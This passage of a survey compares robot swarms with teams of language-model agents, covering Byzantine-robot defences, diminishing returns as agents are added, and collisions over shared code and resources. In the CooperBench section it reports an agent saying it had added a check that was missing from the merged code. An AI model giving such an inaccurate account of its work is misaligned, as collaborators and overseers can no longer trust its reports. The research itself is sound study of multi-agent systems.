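The exact numbers are uncertain, since Bjerknes and Winfield extrapolated from ten robots and the 90% requirement may not hold for larger swarms. But the argument requires only that recovery takes longer in a larger swarm and that more robots produce more breakdowns. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need a way to detect and isolate faulty members, much like an immune system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposed fixing gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all its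 tests, this worked at least as well as waiting for robots to fail.

### False reports and a token economy

Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it does not behave as intended, whether because of a bug, a broken part or an attack. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) studied robots that send false measurements. Up to 24 real robots drove around a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. The Byzantine robots always reported 0%.

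The robots kept their records on a blockchain, a shared log of which every robot holds a copy and which no single robot can alter. A program stored in the log, known as a smart contract, applied these rules:

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. When there are as many estimates as robots, the contract averages them. In later rounds it first discards any estimate too far from the current average.
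3. Robots whose estimates the contract accepts get their 40 tokens back and split the tokens of those it rejected. If it rejects 3 estimates out of 16, the other 13 robots each gain about 9 tokens.
4. Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where a block is one batch of entries in the log.

The basic income lets every robot take part at the start, but the payments soon become rare. A block takes at least 15 seconds, so more than two hours pass between the payments at blocks 512 and 1,024. By then a robot whose estimates keep failing can hardly afford to submit more.

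The median error was 0.6 percentage points with no Byzantine robots and stayed below 2.2 points when nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) were Byzantine. A plain average of nine reports of 0% and fifteen of 25% would be 15.6%, an error of more than 9 points. In simulations, the defence worked about as well against robots that reported random values.

The result depends on how far a report can be from the average before the contract rejects it. Strobel and colleagues give this cut-off as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same design, gives it as 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. If the first average is 15.6%, a cut-off of 20 points would accept the false reports of 0%, which are 15.6 points away. A cut-off of 10 would exclude them and narrowly keep the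 honest reports, which are 9.4 points away. With a cut-off of 10, the contract would start to reject honest reports of 25% once more than 40% of the robots report 0%.

The defence also has drawbacks. On eight real robots, the blockchain software raised average processor use from about 5% to 31%, and memory use from about 25% to 40% after an hour. The swarm took longer to agree when more robots were Byzantine, because the contract had fewer valid estimates. The wait for new blocks makes the method unsuitable for split-second control. In one run, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates early on, before they had seen enough of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots from then on.

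If attackers control more than half of the robots, they can falsify the log itself, and no token rule helps. A smaller group can read the contract, which is open to every member, and find ways around its rules. Zakir and colleagues simulated robots that reported values 9 points below the current average, just inside the cut-off, and so lowered the estimate towards zero. In another simulation, where half of the original robots were Byzantine, adding honest robots did not correct the estimate, because the contract compared their correct reports with an average that was already wrong.

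### Members with other goals or power over their teammates

Security research on robot swarms mostly deals with protecting messages and keeping intruders out. *Threats to the Swarm*, a survey that compares swarms with related technologies, singles out swarms' unusual communication channels and the difficulty of defining a member's identity. Laing, Ng and colleagues, in *Security in Swarm Robotics*, focus on secure communication and the kinds of adversary it must withstand. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, list false satellite-navigation signals, insider threats and attacks that spread from drone to drone. To counter insiders, they propose using a drone's behaviour to judge whether to trust it. None of the three papers lists the threat of a member that legitimately controls its teammates' access and misuses that control, as a language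 model agent with shared permissions might.

Research on task allocation generally covers hostile members even less. Parker explicitly excludes competing robots, and Zakir and colleagues observe that most swarm studies either fix the membership in advance or assume that no member is malicious. One exception is *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023), which considers robots whose owners have competing interests. It proposes a market in which robots buy and sell information, so that they profit from cooperating.

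Zakir and colleagues' system comes closest to letting robots control one another's access. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the contract expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. The robots keep their detection methods private, so attackers can't simply read the rules and stay within them. A new robot must submit a minimum number of valid estimates before it can vote.

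In one simulation, 12 honest robots faced Byzantine newcomers, with two more arriving after every expulsion. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates before they could vote, the Byzantine share rose as high as 80%, but the honest robots expelled enough newcomers to bring it below a third by the end. When one estimate was enough, the newcomers voted out the honest robots and the Byzantine share reached 100%. The designers had fixed the voting rules in advance, so the robots could vote only on who stayed.

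## Does adding language model agents bring diminishing returns?

In most experiments so far, each added language model agent has contributed less than the one before, and in some, large teams have done worse than small ones. The main exceptions are searches that agents can carry out without waiting for one another. Crowding is the main cause of diminishing returns in robot teams, but it explains only a little of the effect in teams of language model agents. These agents more often lose output because they split a fixed budget, mislead one another or reason so alike that extra members add nothing new.

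### One budget, five ways to organise agents

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 configurations, combining models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five ways of organising agents. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and a team got the same total computing budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

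Four of the five arrangements are teams, with three working agents by default. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead hands out subtasks and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate for three rounds and then vote. A hybrid team has a lead, but its members can also message each other.

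The table shows the four benchmarks already in the December 2025 preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse companies | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many websites | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
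| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Financial questions divide easily, because one agent can read company filings while another looks for news about a merger. In PlanCraft, however, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second, although everyone could see the inventory, and the only necessary work to a third. Surplus agents would have sat idle and done no harm in the ten-task backlog, but here they used up the budget. Kim and Liu (2026) conclude in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the preprint, that communication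 left too little of the budget for the task itself.

Kim and colleagues define overhead as the extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents 11.4, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3, so overhead ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for the hybrid team. If 4,800 tokens were spread evenly across turns, a single agent would have about 670 per turn and a hybrid team about 110.

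The fixed budget also makes these results hard to compare with the robot curves. Each robot that Rosenfeld and colleagues added came with its own motors and nine minutes of operating time, whereas each agent added here leaves less computing for the others. A loss therefore shows that dividing a budget was worse than leaving it with one agent, not that an extra agent with its own budget would do harm.

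The preprint also reported that teams lose more on tasks with many tools, since coordination leaves each agent less budget for using them. The 2026 version applies a stricter test that treats results from the same benchmark as related rather than independent, and the effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.205). Workbench, which has the most tools of the four benchmarks, shows only modest changes in either direction.

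### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They estimated this threshold with a regression, a formula fitted to all the results, in which the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone. The effect is positive at low success rates and becomes negative above about 45%.

Under the stricter test, the single agent's success rate still significantly predicts performance (p = 0.004), but the term that combines it with team size, which produces the threshold, does not (p = 0.105). Better evidence for the threshold comes from two benchmarks added later, SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), where it correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of cases. On SWE-bench, for example, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centralised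 team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%.

Each of those percentages comes from 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. Bad luck lowers a single agent's score and tends to make a team look better by comparison, while good luck does the opposite, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. If the threshold holds, teams will stop helping on any given task once models are good enough at it, though people may then give the models harder tasks.

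### Error amplification and the predictive formula

In the preprint, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The difference arises because a team lead checks its members' work before combining it, while nobody checks the work of independent agents.

These numbers can't be ratios of failed tasks, although the preprint defined them that way. Single agents failed 53% of tasks, so no team could fail twice as often. Independent agents failed 63%, or 1.2 times as often. The revised version keeps the large numbers but labels them as measurements of execution traces (the step-by-step records of each run) and measures failed tasks separately. Centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents, 46.3% against 46.6%, though they may well stop many mistakes from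 spreading.

The regression also predicts how well a given configuration will do. In the preprint, it explained 52% of the variance in results it had not been fitted to. After Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks, this fell to 37%, or 41% when they rated each model by its average success as a single agent instead of by a general intelligence index. The regression can't cleanly separate the effects of the overhead and error measures, because each has just one value per arrangement, the same for every benchmark.

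The formula is better at ranking the arrangements, and it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer models (GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3), it predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best, and each time a centralised or decentralised team scored higher.

Most of these comparisons use one team size, so they provide little evidence of how performance changes as teams grow. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues ran two Gemini models in teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents. The number of turns also grew more than proportionally with team size. A curve fitted to small teams gives an estimate of about 157 turns for ten agents, more than 20 times as many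 as for one.

### Agents that talk in turn

Adding an agent can do harm even when the new agent has its own budget. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in a chain. Each agent read the whole conversation so far and added its view, and after three rounds the first agent gave the team's answer. Because every agent read what the others had written, the number of tokens used grew with the square of the team size.

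Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse as the team grew. For models about ten times as large, accuracy often rose until the team had a handful of agents, then fell. Accuracy fell most in subjects that need logical reasoning. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B scored 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than it did alone.

Long conversations can confuse a model no matter who wrote them, so Li and colleagues padded the shorter ones with neutral filler until all were the same length. Accuracy still peaked and then fell as they added agents. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 72B was right 61% of the time with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, and the remaining explanation is the content of the agents' messages.

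Messages between agents can mislead them, as happened on a question about Aristotle's idea of knowing what is wrong and doing it anyway. In teams of four or five, the agents filled the conversation with apologies and praise, and some confused the idea with a different Greek concept. With eight agents, enough repeated the right answer to outweigh the confusion, and accuracy in philosophy partly recovered. Errors can do more damage in a mathematical proof, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

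The exact peaks are uncertain because each subject had only 17 questions, each asked three times. The fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with AutoGen, a framework in which agents debate more freely, but accuracy in algebra dropped from 75% with five agents to 50% with six. A gradual build-up of overhead would not produce such a sudden drop, so some of it is probably chance.

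### Identical agents repeat one another

Two copies of a model can easily give the same answer for the same reasons, whereas two robots can't deliver the same puck. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of small open models that voted or debated on seven benchmarks. As identical agents were added, performance improved at first and then levelled off. Two agents that differed, for example in their underlying model or assigned persona, matched or beat 16 identical ones.

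Their theory counts effective channels, meaning sources of evidence that don't duplicate one another. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way make up one channel. If K is the number of channels and α is the chance that a new channel turns up evidence the team still lacks, the team recovers on average at least this share of the information it needs:

1 − e^(−αK)

With α = 0.5, the guaranteed share is 39% for one channel, 63% for two and 78% for three. Each added channel raises the share, but by less than the one before. Teams of identical agents level off at a low share because adding agents does not increase K, the number of channels.

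Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure the duplication directly. Let ρ be the correlation between agents' answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The effective size of a team of N agents is:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ stays constant, this is Amdahl's law with correlation in place of serial work, and the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. When copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model debated hard arithmetic problems, ρ was about 0.57, so thirty copies had an effective size of only 1.8, compared with about six without debate. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before debating, so thirty gave hardly more variety than one.

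Debate improved individual answers, but the agents improved almost as much when they reread their own earlier answers. On the arithmetic problems, a placebo in which they read answers to unrelated questions also helped almost as much. The gain apparently came from reconsidering the problem, not from anything the other agents contributed. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

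Mixing models can also lower a team's performance. On web searches, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the strong model, while decentralised mixtures scored 2 points above. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that the best eight-agent teams combined GPT-4o, which relied more on its own observations, with GPT-5.4, which considered more alternative interpretations. Mixing models seems to help more when they make different mistakes than when some are just worse than others.

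### Searches that keep paying off

Returns are less likely to level off when a team looks for many separate things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The swarm, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while independent agents, each assigned to particular code, found 21.

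The swarm's lead over the independent agents is smaller than it looks, partly because the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were also outside the core directories, where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judges that the swarm and the independent agents found a comparable number of flaws per token. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to come from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find, although its agents also built tools and specialised.

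The independent agents found 21 flaws, but the swarm also found 12 of these, so the independent agents added only nine to the swarm's 266. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but that is more than half of what the independent agents found.

The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the code was not running out of them. This doesn't show how much an additional agent would add, because the comparison includes only one size of swarm. The result resembles what happened when Rosenfeld and colleagues removed the home base from their foraging arena and 30 robots stopped getting in each other's way. The agents could also search different code without passing through one spot.

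Some recent experiments vary the size of very large teams. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Each agent publishes what it finds and reads only a small part of what the others have published, and nobody assigns subtasks. In competing systems, the amount each agent read grew without limit, and adding agents brought diminishing or negative returns. Unlike the robots whose dead motors held a swarm in place, an agent that failed at every step did no visible harm. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without it.

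*Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compares simulated populations of 100 and 500 agents. In an existing system, the larger population raised a realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0%, while the agents became more alike. In a new system designed to keep the agents different, the score rose from 82.9% to 85.3%.

The type of task probably explains much of this disagreement. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30, uses a classification by the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a disjunctive task, the team succeeds if any member does. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, a team of ten finds it 65% of the time and a team of thirty 96%. In a compensatory task, the team averages its members' judgements, which cancels out random errors but not errors they all share.

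### Which results match the robot curve?

Few of the agent studies clearly show a critical team size, beyond which total output falls.

| Study | Team sizes | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Decline after a peak in some teams | Divided budget, lossy messages |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 8 | Decline, usually after a peak | Misleading and redundant messages |
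| Yang and colleagues | Up to 16 | Plateau for identical agents | Redundant reasoning |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 1 to 30 | Plateau in effective size | Redundant reasoning |
| Anthropic, game-building swarms | 10 to 80 | Falling share of merged changes | Contention over shared code |

Contention, the usual cause in robot teams, appears only in the last row. Each of those swarms built a game in one code repository, and members submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when merged. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, especially with older models. The total number merged may still have risen, so even this result does not prove that there is a critical team size.

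The effect of losing information in messages is hard to separate from the effect of dividing a token budget among agents. A team lead has to compress what it knows into short instructions, and writing them uses tokens, so Kim and colleagues' teams had both problems. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a theory in which a hierarchy of agents approaches a saturation point, beyond which only better communication or making the agents' failures less similar will help.

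The Universal Scalability Law does seem right that where the peak falls depends mostly on b, the overhead of keeping every member up to date with every other. This overhead is high in Li and colleagues' chain, where every agent reads everything, and the chain peaked at a handful of agents. The system that limited how much each agent reads was still improving at 128 agents. These experiments used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

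Redundant reasoning has no close counterpart in the foraging experiments. It matters more for groups that vote, like the robots that judged the colour of a floor. Voting helps most when members make different mistakes, but copies of one model make many of the same ones.

### Fitting a curve to three pilot runs

A deployer can estimate the constants of the Universal Scalability Law from three team sizes, one of them a single agent. Each team should get the same kind of tasks and the same amount of time, and each agent the same budget. C is the number of tasks a team completes correctly divided by the number a single agent completes. The formula then rearranges into a straight line:

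(N/C − 1) / (N − 1) = a + bN

Suppose one agent completes 100 tasks, four complete 310 and eight complete 440.

1. C is 3.1 for four agents and 4.4 for eight.
2. The left side of the equation is 0.0968 for four agents and 0.1169 for eight.
3. The difference, divided by the four extra agents, gives b = 0.0050.
4. Subtracting 4b from 0.0968 gives a = 0.077.
5. The critical team size, √((1 − a)/b), is about 14.

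The estimate is fragile, as small changes in the result for eight agents show.

| Tasks completed by eight agents | b | Critical team size |
|---|---|---|
| 418 (5% fewer) | 0.0084 | 11 |
| 440 | 0.0050 | 14 |
| 462 (5% more) | 0.0019 | 22 |
| 484 (10% more) | −0.0009 | None |

Results from language model agents vary from run to run, so the deployer should repeat each pilot several times. Three team sizes also leave no data to check the formula, so a fourth pilot near the predicted peak is worthwhile. Pilots with one, three and five agents could have missed the decline that Gemini 2.0 Flash showed beyond seven agents.

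For teams that vote on answers, Bertalanič and Fortuna fit a different curve, to teams of two, three and five. The deployer measures how often two agents give the same answer, converts this to a correlation, and fits:

ρ = cN^(−β)

If β is near 0, more agents of the same kind will add almost nothing. The predictions for teams of 7 to 30 had an average error of at most 12%, and the method doesn't require the right answers. But effective size measures variety, not accuracy, so it can't be used to detect a decline in correct answers.

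## What do language model agents collide over when they share work?

Language model agents collide mainly over shared code, but also over test servers, job queues and one another's attention. Some of these collisions resemble robots meeting in a doorway and have similar remedies. Others have no robot equivalent, because two agents can avoid interfering with each other and still write code that fails when combined.

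The table lists the resources that take the place of floor space. A branch is a separate line of work within a code repository.

| Shared resource | Typical clash | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| File | Two agents change the same lines | At the merge, or possibly never if they share one folder |
| Branch name | Two agents pick the same one | When the second agent uploads its branch |
| Test runner | One agent's half-finished edit breaks another's test | At once, but the cause is unclear |
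| Job queue | Requests arrive faster than the queue can accept them | At once |
| Database or network port | One agent's test changes data that another's relies on | As a puzzling test failure |
| A teammate's attention | A question goes unanswered | Often only when the finished work doesn't fit |

### Two agents in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks, each of which gives two agents different features to add to the same open-source program. In one task, the first agent has to keep an image editable after saving, while the second has to back up any file that saving would overwrite, so both need to change the saving process. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every task that passes all the tests, so the two features are always compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

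Each agent works in its own copy of the code, sees only its own assignment and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that agents don't fail over formatting. For comparison, a single agent tries to implement both features.

GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks alone and 28% as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 26%. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

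In a later version of the study, from October, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could implement its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Some loss might be unavoidable, since splitting a job has drawbacks for people too.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, some of that drop is expected, because more features have to work at once. If two independent features both work in 68.6% of cases, each works about 83% of the time. At that rate, success would be 57% with three features and 47% with four, so the actual results were clearly worse.

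### Newer scores

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, compile more recent results, including CooperBench's own runs of GPT-5.5.

| Arrangement | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 48% | 55.5% | 55% |
| Two peers | 28% | 50.5% | 28% |
| Lead and member | – | 61.8% | – |

The loss from splitting the work shrank from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to 5 with GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.5 peers also shared a code repository, so the change of model may not explain the whole improvement. Opus 4.6 agents still succeeded only half as often in pairs as alone.

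Sharing a repository also caused a new kind of failure, in which both agents produced identical patches. Each agent had pulled in the other's work, and both ended up with the same feature and lost the other one. CooperBench (2026), the project's own report, puts the rate of identical patches at 32% for the GPT-5.5 peers.

Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, lets agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software enforces. They report that two Relic peers solved 79.1% of tasks, but that figure excludes 183 tasks they judged to be broken. They made those judgments in an audit while running Relic, which had failed 123 of the excluded tasks and passed 21. With those tasks included, Relic scored 63.0%, almost the same as the 63.5% that a GPT-5.5 lead and member scored on the same full set.

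Some of the tasks seem faulty. In one case, the instructions call a setting "compress" but the hidden test checks for "compression". But such faults also hurt single agents, and excluding the 183 tasks widens the gap between one GPT-5.5 agent and two peers from 5 to 7 points.

### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

The agents in the original CooperBench study used up to a fifth of their actions to send messages. With four of the five models, messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, but it did not significantly improve success with any of them. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, and pairs that avoided conflicts named more files and line numbers. (These are correlations, and agents may also plan better on tasks that are easier to divide.)

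Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing spatial coordination, which means agreeing who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which means agreeing what the code should do. One pair of agents divided up the lines successfully but failed because they never discussed what values their code should use. Robots that deliver identical pucks need only spatial coordination.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

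- Expectation (42%): an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- Commitment (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at certain lines and later reported it done, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- Communication (26%): the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply.

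The order of the causes is uncertain because there were only 50 attempts, and expectation and commitment are just five cases apart. But lack of information was not the main problem in most of the attempts. For example, in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned its partner that adding a section that included the first agent's code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did so.

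When agents work in separate copies of the code, they have trouble checking each other's promises. An agent can't see a partner's unfinished branch, so it has to either trust the partner's report or ignore it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange details a partner can verify, such as the exact form of a function that both will use.

### File territories in large swarms

Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Some swarms formed their own teams, some were told which teams to form, and some had an agent acting as chief executive. These differences had little effect, but the choice of model mattered a great deal.

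With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Swarms of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted toward the files the agent wrote more of. An agent that wrote 90% of the only file it touched would score 0.1. The median agent in these swarms scored very low. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared a relatively large amount of code and merged most of their work.

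The second pattern resembles the territories used by Goldberg and Matarić's robots. Those territories slowed the robots down, partly because one robot had to carry every puck from the boundary to home. Agents don't have to carry code, so file territories should slow them down less. But territories make it harder to build features that cross a boundary. If one agent owns the billing service and another owns the invoice page, a change to how the shop records discounts requires both to act, and each may wait for the other or guess what it will do.

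Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how large that loss is. Every model's games were bad, with confusing interfaces and action that did not run at human speed. The share of merged pull requests measures how freely work moved through the repository, not how good the work was. Low code sharing can also be sensible, because clear ownership prevents conflicts. Sonnet 5's results show that agents can share files without blocking one another, but not that sharing produced a better game.

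### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment and 18 created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects, a program that draws images by tracing light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

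Carlini's agents had a related problem when they all got stuck on the same bug in their own compiler while trying to build the Linux kernel. A lock on the task list could not solve that, because the agents had no separate tasks to claim.

Agents that act alike do the most damage when capacity is limited. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests. Requesting more often is reasonable for one agent, but when all of them do it, they mostly add traffic.

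Randomness fixes some of these problems. Software can add a random number to each branch name, and robots can similarly slip past each other if their steering is slightly noisy. In the queue, random timing would only change which agent gets the next slot. To handle overload, computer networks also make each sender wait longer after every failure, which reduces the number of requests. A designer can do the same for agents or limit how often each one can send a request.

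### Deadlock and random tie-breaking

Agents can also block one another by holding resources. Suppose one agent has reserved the test database and needs the web server, while another has reserved the server and needs the database. If neither releases its resource, both wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers, a classic version of the problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. At every step, all the agents choose at once whether to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, let go or wait. If everyone starts by grabbing the left fork, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. An episode also counts as a deadlock if it reaches its 30-step limit before everyone has eaten enough.

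With no special instructions or messages, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that chose moves at random deadlocked only 13% of the time, although the difference between them and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2 produced about 50% more meals per step than the random players.

The researchers then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 or 30 episodes for each.

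| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to consider what others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to pause at random before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

A single round of messages was probably too little because the agents all announced their plans together and had no chance to revise them.

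Random tie-breaking therefore seems to help language models avoid deadlock, as it helps robots, but the fixed rule produced more than twice as many meals. The result for random pauses is also less certain than it looks, because Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the instruction as random timing but attribute its low output to a rule that reduces one particular philosopher's meals, which would be a different instruction.

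Under the fixed rule, even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents took the left. A fixed ranking starved the junior robot in Mitra and Shell's corridor because that robot always had to give way, but the fork rule sets only which fork each agent takes first. Software agents can do the equivalent by reserving shared resources in one agreed order, such as the database before the server. An agent waiting for the database then can't already be holding the server.

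Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10% when the table doubled from five agents to ten. Each new agent brought another fork, so this doesn't show that crowding helps. By contrast, agents added to a project usually have to share the existing test server.

### Locks and late checks

With a lock, an agent must reserve a resource before using it, and the other agents have to wait. With optimistic writes, all the agents can work at once, and the system checks for conflicts when they save. Carlini's agents used locks to claim tasks. Pull requests are closer to optimistic writes, because the agent does the work first and finds out afterwards whether it conflicts with other changes.

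Whether a lock is worthwhile depends on how long the work takes and how often it conflicts with other work. Claiming a task takes less than a second, and a duplicate claim can waste hours, so a lock is worthwhile. Editing a file might take an hour. If another agent's edit conflicts with it one time in five, and a repair takes 30 minutes, working without a lock adds an average of six minutes. A lock could make the second agent wait the full hour unless it has something else to do.

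A realistic rate of merge conflicts between coding agents from the same product is about one in five. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five coding products and found that 79% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same repository. They replayed the merges for 716 pairs of requests. Pairs from the same product conflicted 19.8% of the time, and pairs from different products conflicted 41.7% of the time.

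About 42% of the conflicts were over whether a file should exist or who should create it. Either one agent had deleted a file that the other was changing, or both had created the same file with different contents.

Pairs of agents from the same product clashed half as often as pairs from different products, which suggests that sameness isn't the main cause of conflicts. One possible reason for the lower rate is that a single user had given the same-product agents separate jobs. The two groups also came from different repositories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mixing products.

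### What separate working copies prevent

Most agent teams now avoid working in one folder. The version-control program git can create a linked working copy, called a worktree, for each agent. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), without worktrees agents overwrite files that others are editing, tests fail for unrelated reasons, and agents compete for git's index. With worktrees, conflicting edits surface at the merge, when git can detect them, rather than during the work, when they can silently corrupt files.

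Worktrees give each agent a separate copy of the code, but the programs the agents run still share network ports, databases and outside services unless someone separates those too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), worktrees in Claude Code also share the repository's git data and project plugins. If a user tells the software to stop asking before it runs a command in one worktree, that approval usually applies in all of them, which affects safety as well as collisions.

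Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a team around separate copies. Their procedure for combining work is:

1. Each agent edits its own copy and tests the result.
2. It submits the change, and a manager agent tries to merge it into the main version.
3. If there is a conflict, the agent that submitted the change fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

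The team also forbids agents to submit changes to some files that many parts of the program use. In effect, the agent that finishes second has to give way, even if it has done more work. When Zuluaga's robots met in a corridor, which one backed out depended on how much effort each had invested.

On a benchmark that requires agents to write Python libraries, a team using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.1%, compared with 53.1% for a single agent. The team took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. It also differed from the single agent in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from separate copies.

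### Clashes that surface late

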